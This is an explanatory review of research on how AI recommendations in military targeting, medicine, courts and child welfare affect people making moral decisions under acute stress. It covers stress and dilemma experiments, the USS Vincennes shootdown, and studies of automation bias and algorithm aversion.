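# How AI advice affects people who make moral decisions under stress

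## Who takes AI advice under stress, and how its effects are studied

AI advice is a recommendation, label or prediction from an AI system that a person may accept or reject before deciding. Soldiers, doctors, judges and social workers now receive it while making decisions, often in a hurry, that can lead to someone losing their life, their liberty or their children. For example, an intelligence officer may have seconds to approve or refuse an air strike on a man whom a targeting system has marked as a militant. She can decide at once or open the file behind the recommendation, which takes time she may not have. Psychologists, philosophers and military researchers want to know whether the recommendation changes her decision, her moral judgement, her feelings afterwards, and how far she sees the outcome as her own doing. They also want to know whether stress strengthens any of these effects.

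### Where people take such advice

The US military's main tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how an operator uses it. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video for possible targets, and a yellow box appears around each one. The operator selects a target and sees which aircraft or missiles are close enough to hit it, with the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. An algorithm can rank these options. The operator then orders the strike from the same screen. The operator therefore gets advice at least twice, first about what the object is and then about how to attack it.

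Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that by early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had licences for Maven. They also repeat the comparison that made Maven well known, that in 2022 an Army corps did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Aircrews also get machine-sorted information. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that a US Air Force general credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early US military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

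Maven was used on a new scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, consistent with the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the third week. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the campaign, said publicly in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools turn processes of hours or days into seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

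These figures don't show how long a person looked at each target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers work in parallel. If twenty of them had shared the list evenly, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Cooper was describing data processing when he said "seconds", and he gave no figure for human review. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, quotes an earlier analysis of Maven that gives the goal of helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour", or one every 3.6 seconds, but nobody has reported measuring that rate.

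People disagree about the quality of the review, and neither side has much data. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have for it is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. Klare quotes a researcher at the London institute Chatham House who fears that approval could become "a mere formality", and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar testimony to Congress. The strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war increased this worry, although AI's part in the strike remains unclear. CSIS, by contrast, holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment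 on how Maven had performed. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, seems right to conclude that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear".

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and that its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, and that staff often served as a "rubber stamp".

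The 20-second figure came from that one source but has since been widely repeated. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up in +972 Magazine, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and adds that the officers knew the system misidentified people in about 10 percent of cases. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify what they said.

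The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) disputes the officers' account. In a written reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The reply contradicts the officers on what Lavender is. It conflicts less directly with them on the speed of review, because it gives no review times and an officer could spend 20 seconds on a required independent examination. In both accounts, a human approved the strikes.

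Outside the military, the advice usually comes as a score or a flag. In hospitals, software reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other programs mark suspected bleeding on a brain scan and move the patient up the radiologist's list. Judges in many American courts see a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence if released before trial, and bail hearings often last only minutes. Since 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to send an investigator. Many of the court scores are weighted checklists, much simpler than the models inside Maven, but in each of these settings someone has to decide what to do about a stranger with a machine's assessment in front of them.

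### Advice, delegation and stress

Advice differs from delegation, in which a person hands the decision or the act itself to the AI and makes no separate choice afterwards. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the United States deployed in the 1980s. Once an operator activates their automatic mode, these systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft without a human decision about each one. A Lavender officer with 20 seconds per name still makes a choice about each, however limited, so her case counts as advice. Experimental findings about people who delegate a task may not apply to people who make the final decision themselves.

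Acute stress is distinct from time pressure, workload and high stakes. It is a short-lived bodily and mental response to threat or high demand, which researchers measure with hormones, heart rate or self-report. Time pressure is a time limit short enough to constrain thought. It can cause stress, but an experienced analyst may work through a fast queue without becoming stressed. Workload is how much a person has to handle at once or over a shift, and a call screener can be overloaded even when no single case has a deadline. Stakes are high when a mistake can do serious harm, which can be true without time pressure, as when a judge has a week to decide on a sentence.

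Reports from the field mix these together. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* considers why officers might have reviewed targets so hurriedly, if the press accounts are true. It suggests automation bias (following wrong machine advice when one could have known better), pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Testing that explanation would require a different experiment for each part. The public accounts from Gaza and Iran describe short review times and long target lists, but they contain no heart rates, hormone levels or stress questionnaires, so it is only a reasonable guess that the officers were under acute stress.

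### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence comes from an experiment that psychologists call the judge-advisor design, because field reports cannot show what an officer would have decided without AI advice. A participant reads a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and makes a first judgement. The experimenter then shows the participant a recommendation, and the participant makes a final judgement, which may be the same as the first. Any movement towards the recommendation counts as deference, whether or not the recommendation was right.

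The experimenter chooses the recommendations, and so knows which are wrong and can vary how many are. Some participants may see the same recommendation attributed to a human expert, which separates the effect of advice in general from the effect of its coming from a machine. To study stress, the experimenter might have half the participants hold a hand in ice water or give a speech to an unfriendly panel before the first judgement, while the others do a task that isn't stressful. To study time pressure, the experimenter only needs to show a countdown on the screen.

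When the judgement is a choice between options, researchers usually measure the switching rate, which is how often participants change to the recommended option when their first choice differed from it. Suppose a participant disagrees with the machine 100 times and switches 40 times. The switching rate is 40 percent, but this figure alone does not measure whether the switching was wise. Suppose the machine was right in 60 of the 100 cases, and the participant switched in 30 of those and in 10 of the 40 cases where it was wrong. The rate is then 50 percent for right advice and 25 percent for wrong advice. The 10 switches to a wrong answer are evidence of automation bias. The 30 refusals of right advice are evidence of algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgement.

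When the judgement is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 20 percent chance that a patient has a bleed in the brain, an AI system estimates 60 percent, and the doctor then revises her estimate to 30 percent. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between her first estimate and the AI's that she moved, which here is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A value of 0 means the advice didn't change her estimate, 0.5 means she moved halfway, and 1 means she adopted the AI's estimate.

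Weight of advice cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes can produce absurd values. For example, a doctor who starts at 58, is advised 60 and ends at 64 has a weight of advice of 3. Researchers often drop such cases or cap the values between 0 and 1, and this choice somewhat affects the average. Neither measure captures the effect of advice that agrees with a person's first judgement. Such agreement may make her surer and stop her from looking further, which could matter a great deal in a strike cell.

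A bigger difficulty is that people in the field seldom record a first judgement. By the time the Maven operator looks at the video, the yellow box is already there. Some experiments copy this by showing the advice from the start and comparing the decisions with those that people make without it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used this design in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked Australian officer cadets to shoot or hold fire at figures in video clips with and without machine-style labels. This design is closer to the job, but it shows only a difference between averages, so the experimenter cannot tell which decisions the advice changed. Recording a first judgement makes that possible, but asking people to commit themselves before they see the advice may make them less open to it than a real operator would be.

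### Agency, responsibility and blame

AI advice can affect more than the decision itself, and studying those other effects requires four notions that people often confuse: sense of agency, felt responsibility, blame and moral responsibility. Suppose the officer approves the strike and the man turns out to have been a civilian. Her sense of agency is her experience of causing and controlling the strike, which may have been faint because the system picked the man and she only clicked. Her felt responsibility is how responsible she says she feels, and months later she may feel very responsible. Blame is the responsibility and punishment that other people assign to her. An inquiry might assign her none and fault the unit that supplied the data. Moral responsibility is whether she actually deserves praise or blame, whatever she feels and whatever the inquiry found. If the file held a plain sign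 of the error, and she had time to open it but didn't bother, there is a good case that she is morally responsible for the death even though nobody blames her. An experimenter can measure how much control she felt, ask how responsible she feels, and ask other people how severely they would punish her, but whether she is morally responsible has to be settled by argument.

### What people expect the advice to do

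Dobos and colleagues sort military ethicists' expectations into an optimistic and a pessimistic story, and add a possibility they think both sides overlook.

Optimists expect AI to improve military decisions. A system that identifies weapons and vehicles quickly should reduce the mistakes soldiers make when information is poor and time is short, and so reduce accidental civilian deaths. Processing information faster should also help commanders keep their operations within the law as the pace of fighting rises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that software needs no sleep and does not suffer from stress.

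Pessimists expect people to rely on the machine too much. An officer may follow a wrong recommendation even when what she sees contradicts it, or miss a danger because the system did not flag it. She may also take less care because she uses the machine's part in the decision to distance herself from guilt and personal accountability, which the literature calls moral buffering. Over the years she may lose the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral reasons because she rarely has to. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling.

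The "little effect" view is that people may give the advice hardly any weight. They have trusted their own senses all their lives, so they may believe what they see over a label on a screen, particularly if someone has warned them that the label could be wrong. If so, neither the benefits nor the dangers of the advice would appear, at least where people can look at the evidence directly.

These expectations correspond roughly to different switching rates. If the optimists are right, people should switch often when the machine is right and seldom when it is wrong, with or without stress. If the pessimists are right, people should often switch to wrong advice, and do so more as stress or time pressure rises. If the advice has little effect, both rates should stay close to the rate at which people change their minds without advice.

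## What stress does to judgement without AI

Stress can change moral decisions even without AI. If stressed officers approve fewer strikes than calm ones, and both groups get the same AI advice, the stress alone might explain the difference. Any claim about how AI advice affects stressed people therefore needs a baseline without AI. Most of the evidence for that baseline comes from university students who judged written dilemmas after a psychologist had made them anxious, so it is only a rough guide to how people decide in a strike cell or an emergency ward.

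### Attention, memory and habit

Acute stress triggers two bodily responses. The sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart within seconds. A slower chain of hormones, which starts in the brain and ends in the adrenal glands, raises cortisol over the following minutes. Both responses affect the frontal brain regions that people use to plan and control attention, and stressed people tend to get worse at telling relevant information from irrelevant.

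*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for immediate use, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of seeing a problem. An officer who compares a live video with an intelligence file needs working memory to remember one while she studies the other. She needs cognitive flexibility to give up her first impression if the two conflict.

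Stress also seems to shift people from deliberation towards habit. Someone who deliberates picks an action for the result she expects, while someone acting from habit does what she has usually done in similar situations. A paramedic who has drilled resuscitation a hundred times may perform it better without deliberating, but the same drill will mislead her if the case only looks familiar.

Psychologists most often induce this state with the Trier Social Stress Test. The participant rests while the experimenter takes a first saliva sample. She then meets a small panel of strangers, with a camera running, and learns that she must give a speech, typically as a job applicant. She has a few minutes to prepare and then speaks for about five minutes without notes. The panel members keep neutral expressions and offer no encouragement, and if she stops talking they tell her that she still has time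 left. For another five minutes she counts backwards aloud, for example from 1,022 in steps of 13, and starts again after every mistake. The experimenter takes further saliva samples afterwards, because cortisol peaks some time after the tasks. Control participants do an easier version without a panel.

Using arithmetic to stress people is a weakness in research on moral judgement, because it may also tire them. Li, Gao and Zhang (2022), in *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, avoided this problem by telling students to prepare a speech to give after the moral task. The students never gave the speech, but their heart rates rose by about 12 beats a minute, compared with less than one in a control group that thought about a past holiday.

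### Two processes and three parameters

The moral task in these experiments is usually a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, the participant can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, she can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. Psychologists call the choice that saves the most lives utilitarian, because it is based on consequences, and the refusal deontological, because it fits a duty or a prohibition, such as the one against killing. They call the footbridge case personal, because the participant attacks someone directly, and the switch case impersonal, because she redirects an existing threat.

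Joshua Greene's dual-process account attributes the difference to two kinds of thinking. The thought of pushing the man triggers a fast, automatic emotional reaction against it, which slower, effortful reasoning about the number of lives saved may override. The switch triggers a weaker reaction, so people usually decide by the number of lives. If this is right, anything that hampers effortful reasoning should make people less utilitarian, and stress is an obvious candidate.

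A single yes or no is hard to interpret, however. Someone who won't push the man may believe that killing is wrong, may care little about the difference between five deaths and one, or may prefer to do nothing when in doubt. The CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, separates these possibilities with four versions of each story. A moral norm either forbids the act or requires it, and the act's benefits are either greater or smaller than its costs. From the pattern of answers, researchers estimate three probabilities:

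- C, sensitivity to consequences: the probability that the consequences settle the answer.
- N, sensitivity to norms: the probability that the norm settles it when the consequences don't.
- I, general preference for inaction: the probability that a person does nothing when neither settles it.

A person can accept a forbidden but beneficial act in two ways. Either the consequences settle the matter, or they don't, the norm doesn't either, and she happens not to default to inaction:

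probability of accepting = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.3 and N and I are both 0.5, the probability of acting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 47.5 percent. Stress could lower it to 37 percent by raising N to 0.8, raising I to 0.8 or lowering C to 0.16. Responses to the footbridge type of dilemma can't show which of these happened. They can be distinguished by adding a story in which the norm requires a beneficial act, such as giving a patient a treatment that she needs. There the norm favours acting, so the formula gains a term and becomes C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

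| What stress changes | Accepts a forbidden, beneficial act | Accepts a required, beneficial act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| N rises to 0.8 | 37% | 93% |
| I rises to 0.8 | 37% | 72% |
| C falls to 0.16 | 37% | 79% |

A doctor who has become more sensitive to moral norms (higher N) is more likely to give the treatment, while one who has become more reluctant to act (higher I) is less likely to, even though both look equally "deontological" in the footbridge dilemma.

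### The stress experiments

*Stress alters personal moral decision making* (Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues, 2012) compared 33 students in Trinidad who took the Trier test with 32 controls. The stressed students gave fewer utilitarian answers, but only in personal dilemmas. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022), a systematic review, reports that cortisol in this study had risen 63 percent by the start of the moral task, and that students with a larger cortisol response tended to be less utilitarian (r = −0.27). That correlation accounts for about 7 percent of the variation between people.

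Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012), in *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, found a similar result when they stressed students by having them expect to give a speech, which never took place. The 49 students analysed each judged 20 dilemmas. The stressed group chose the utilitarian option 41.9 percent of the time and the controls 50.4 percent, a difference of fewer than two dilemmas in the set. This time the shift appeared in impersonal dilemmas as well as personal ones. The stressed students were also slower, taking 7.1 seconds per decision against 5.3. This fits poorly with the idea that stress makes people answer intuitively, since intuitive answers should be quick. The researchers wondered whether the students had expected to justify their choices in the speech, so they told a further group that they would have to explain their answers. This made no difference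 to judgements or speed.

Li and colleagues found a bigger effect among 53 students in China. The stressed students accepted the harm in an average of 2.9 of the six dilemmas where it brought a net benefit, compared with 4.2 for the controls. The researchers also used process dissociation, which is older than the CNI model. This method estimates utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately but can't distinguish respect for norms from a preference for inaction. They concluded that stress strengthens the deontological inclination without changing the utilitarian one.

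The second half of that conclusion is weak. The stressed group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on the deontological inclination (p = 0.023) and 0.49 lower on the utilitarian one (p = 0.072). These differences are similar in size but fall on either side of the conventional significance threshold, and 53 people are too few to establish that one is larger than the other. They also found that unpleasant feelings about the dilemmas mediated the effect of stress, which fits the dual-process account. But they measured the feelings without manipulating them, so something else that stress changed could have produced both the feelings and the judgements.

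Fewer studies have used the CNI model. In *Deconfounding the effects of acute stress on abstract moral dilemma judgment*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) gave 24 dilemmas to 78 students, some of them stressed. The stressed students showed both greater sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a stronger general preference for inaction (I), so some of what looked like respect for rules in earlier experiments may have been reluctance to act at all. In *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018) found that, among 197 students, those who reported more long-term stress also made more deontological choices, but this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

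Results are less consistent for everyday dilemmas, in which a person chooses between helping someone and serving her own interests. In Starcke, Polzer and colleagues' *Does stress alter everyday moral decision-making?* (2011), stressed people with higher cortisol made fewer altruistic choices in the more emotional dilemmas. Freitas and Osório report that a 2017 experiment with 50 men found the opposite, more altruism with higher cortisol, and that two later experiments found no clear relation. In their review, which also covered other hormones, the randomised trials met only 38 percent of the quality criteria on average. Many lacked information on how participants were randomised or how many dropped out.

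### Time pressure, and what the pooled studies show

Studies of time pressure are often larger than studies of stress. In an experiment by Suter and Hertwig, described by Li and colleagues, people who had to answer within 8 seconds gave more deontological answers than people who had three minutes. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also found fewer utilitarian judgements under a time limit, and raised the possibility that stress explains such effects. But Tinghög and colleagues tested time pressure and mental load on 1,413 people, more than twenty times as many as in a typical stress experiment, and found no shift in moral judgement.

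*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) asked people whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or a pedestrian. One life was at stake on each side, so neither answer was the utilitarian one. People given five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5 percent of cases, and those given thirty seconds did so in 36.5 percent. The researchers dropped a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the fast condition or too quickly in the slow one, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the time they had.

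In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 students everyday stories in which someone needed help while the student was busy with an important task. Students given 3 or 1.9 seconds to decide chose to help more often than students with no time limit. This doesn't look like a growing preference for inaction, since helping meant interrupting their own task. The limit applied only to the choice, and students could read each story for as long as they liked, so their task was easier than that of an officer who must also read the file within the time limit.

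A meta-analysis pooled 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants. The studies either hampered people's reasoning, with time limits, mental load, fatigue or stress, or encouraged it, for instance by telling them to think carefully. On the dual-process account, people should be more utilitarian when they can reason more freely. The average difference in that direction was 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. There were signs that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02, effectively zero. Studies that stressed or tired people beforehand showed a larger average effect than those that used mental load or instructions, but it was not reliably different from zero either.

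This should lower confidence in the stress experiments. Stressed people consistently refused harmful but beneficial acts more often, but the main experiments had 49 to 78 participants each, and missing results distort the evidence most when studies are small. A modest shift towards refusal under acute stress remains plausible. For time pressure alone, the large null result makes a general shift unlikely.

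### Is a more rule-bound answer a worse one?

A fall in utilitarian answers under stress does not necessarily show a loss of moral competence, even if effortful reasoning produces those answers and stress interferes with it. The answers show which consideration prevailed, but utilitarians and their opponents disagree about which one should have. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent man as a means of saving others will say that the stressed students got more of the answers right.

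A utilitarian also has reason to be cautious. In the dilemmas, pushing the man is certain to save five people, but a real officer has to estimate what a strike will achieve and whom it will kill. If stress has weakened her working memory, those estimates will be worse than usual. A firm rule against attacking civilians takes less working memory to apply and may save more lives than her calculations would. Lawmakers also write some prohibitions, such as the one on torture, specifically for situations in which an exception will look justified.

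Greene takes a less favourable view of automatic reactions, arguing that experience forms them, so they work well on familiar problems and badly on new ones. That is a serious objection to trusting every strong feeling, but it doesn't show that deliberate cost-benefit reasoning is reliable under stress. The CNI result is more clearly worrying, because a higher I may mean that people froze, whereas a higher N at least means that a moral reason decided more of the answers. A medic who freezes can cause her patient's death without breaking any rule against killing.

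Stress can also do harm before anyone weighs a moral reason, by distorting what people take the facts to be.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air defence system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was diving towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not describe this as a case of a crew overriding a correct machine under stress, although it can sound like one.

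The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

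Two separate errors made the airliner look hostile. The first was identifying it as an F-14. Aegis could track an aircraft but couldn't identify its type. The airliner was sending a civilian transponder code, which the system recorded throughout, but an operator briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from a plane on the ground, and he matched it to the wrong aircraft. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late. When another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the airliner remained labelled as an F-14.

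The altitude error came later, in roughly the last half-minute before the decision to fire. The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing the whole time and passed through about 12,000 feet in that last minute. But a petty officer called out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air warfare adviser passed this on as fact without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude increasing, and testified that he had no reason to doubt his men. The captain was watching the small boats, and the large screens he used couldn't display altitude in real time.

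The adviser and the captain never looked at the reading, so "overrode" is the wrong word. It is uncertain what the petty officer saw. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty called in afterwards, suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was sure he was facing an attacking F-14 and his mind rejected whatever didn't fit. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Fogarty as saying that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". That is a reasonable reconstruction, but nobody measured the crew's stress at the time.

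*The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis of the inquiry's data, examines another explanation. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the old number passed to a different aircraft. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have read that aircraft's figures. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, when it was actually doing about 380. If this explanation is right, they read their screens accurately but were looking at the wrong aircraft's figures, and stress perhaps made them less likely to notice.

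The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same airliner. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims. This suggests that the available information could be interpreted correctly, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of stress, because the Sides wasn't fighting the small boats and the airliner wasn't heading straight for it.

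The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one hadn't answered repeated warnings. Fogarty cleared the crew of negligence but concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his own system's information.

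## Deference to AI advice, and whether stress increases it

People can rely on a machine too little, as the captain of the Vincennes may have done, or too much, as an officer does when she approves a wrong name from a targeting system. Deference can therefore be sensible or mistaken. Following wrong advice is automation bias only if the person could have known better. The opposite mistake, refusing good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

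Automation bias takes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). A doctor makes an error of commission when she gives a treatment that the software wrongly recommends, and an error of omission when she misses a bleed because the software raised no alarm. Most experiments on AI advice measure only errors of commission, because they always give participants a recommendation.

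### When it makes sense to follow

Suppose an officer has to say whether a vehicle is military or civilian, and she is right 72 percent of the time. A system that is right 95 percent of the time also gives an answer, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Out of 1,000 vehicles, she gets 280 wrong, and the system gets 266 of those right. She gets the other 720 right, and the system gets 36 of those wrong. So they disagree on 302 vehicles, and the system is right on 266 of them, or 88 percent. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should switch to the system's answer whenever they disagree.

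Now suppose the system guesses at random. They disagree 500 times, and the system is right in 140 of those cases, or 28 percent. She should never switch. If p is her accuracy and a is the system's, the general formula is:

chance that the system is right when they disagree = a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

This exceeds one half whenever a is greater than p. The relevant probability is her chance of being right in the case in front of her, which may differ from her average. The table shows how the chance that the system is right depends on how likely she is to be right about this vehicle.

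| System's accuracy | She is 50% likely to be right | 72% likely | 90% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 68% |
| 72% | 72% | 50% | 22% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 28% | 10% |

If she has no idea, she loses nothing by following even a random adviser. If she is fairly sure, following one is costly.

When the system that is 95 percent accurate agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 72 to 98 percent, provided their errors are independent. The increase is smaller if the same dust cloud can mislead both of them, and there is no increase if the system answers at random.

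The arithmetic also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept when one of them kills a civilian. An officer who always follows the 95 percent system gives up a correct answer in about one of every eight disagreements. That may be acceptable when she switches from "military" to "civilian", but not when she switches from "civilian" to "military" and will fire as a result.

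### How readily people defer

People often defer to a machine when they are unsure of what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students played the operator of an armed drone, with a robot as a partner. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how confident she was. The robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

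Before they started, the students saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It did not analyse the photographs, and it disagreed with the student in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications. In 61.9 percent of these cases, they made a firing decision that went against their first identification. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their final answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Deference was even higher in a second experiment, where 423 American adults online reversed 67.3 percent of identifications when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot's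 design made little difference. People reversed 67.9 percent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent for a machine that showed its answers in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the fall in accuracy shows that the trust was misplaced. It is less clear that the participants could have known better. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether their answers were right. They could have noticed that it disagreed with them in six of the twelve rounds, which is a lot for a good adviser, though a robot that was right 95 percent of the time would still disagree with a typical student in six or more rounds about one time in eight by chance. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching was reasonable if they believed this, but they were wrong to believe it on so little evidence.

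Participants didn't follow the robot blindly. In the first experiment, students' average confidence was 49 out of 100 in the answers they gave up after the robot disagreed, and 66 in those they kept. In both experiments, people were more willing to reverse "enemy" than "ally", so the robot could stop a strike more easily than it could prompt one. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although they had learned nothing new.

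Neither experiment included a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as readily to a colleague. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared AI and human advisers in a study of 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians from nine countries who were under 26 and had attended university. Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the recommendations were wrong.

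Participants switched at similar rates whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Civilians switched 12.1 percent of the time with the AI and 11.1 percent with the human, and cadets 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Testing affected cadets more than civilians. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not, while the civilians' rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

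These rates seem to conflict with the paper's own tables. The overall switching rates in the text are 11.6 percent for civilians and 6.5 percent for cadets, but those in the tables are 23 and 14 percent. The most likely explanation is that the text's rates for AI and human advice are each shares of all the rounds with advice, not just the rounds with that kind of adviser. The civilians' two rates add up to 23.2 percent, almost exactly the figure in the table, and the cadets' add up to 12.6 percent, reasonably close to 14. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but if this inference is right, civilians switched in about 24 percent of the rounds in which an AI advised them.

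Even the rates in the tables include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. About half of the recommendations were wrong, so about half should have contradicted the first answer, however good the person was at the task. Civilians therefore switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements and cadets in roughly 28 percent. These are the figures to compare with the 58 and 67 percent in the drone experiments.

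Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. Civilians switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 percent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent. These percentages appear to be based on all the easy rounds with AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets. On both measures, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians.

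The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, and concludes that people rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is hard to believe because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

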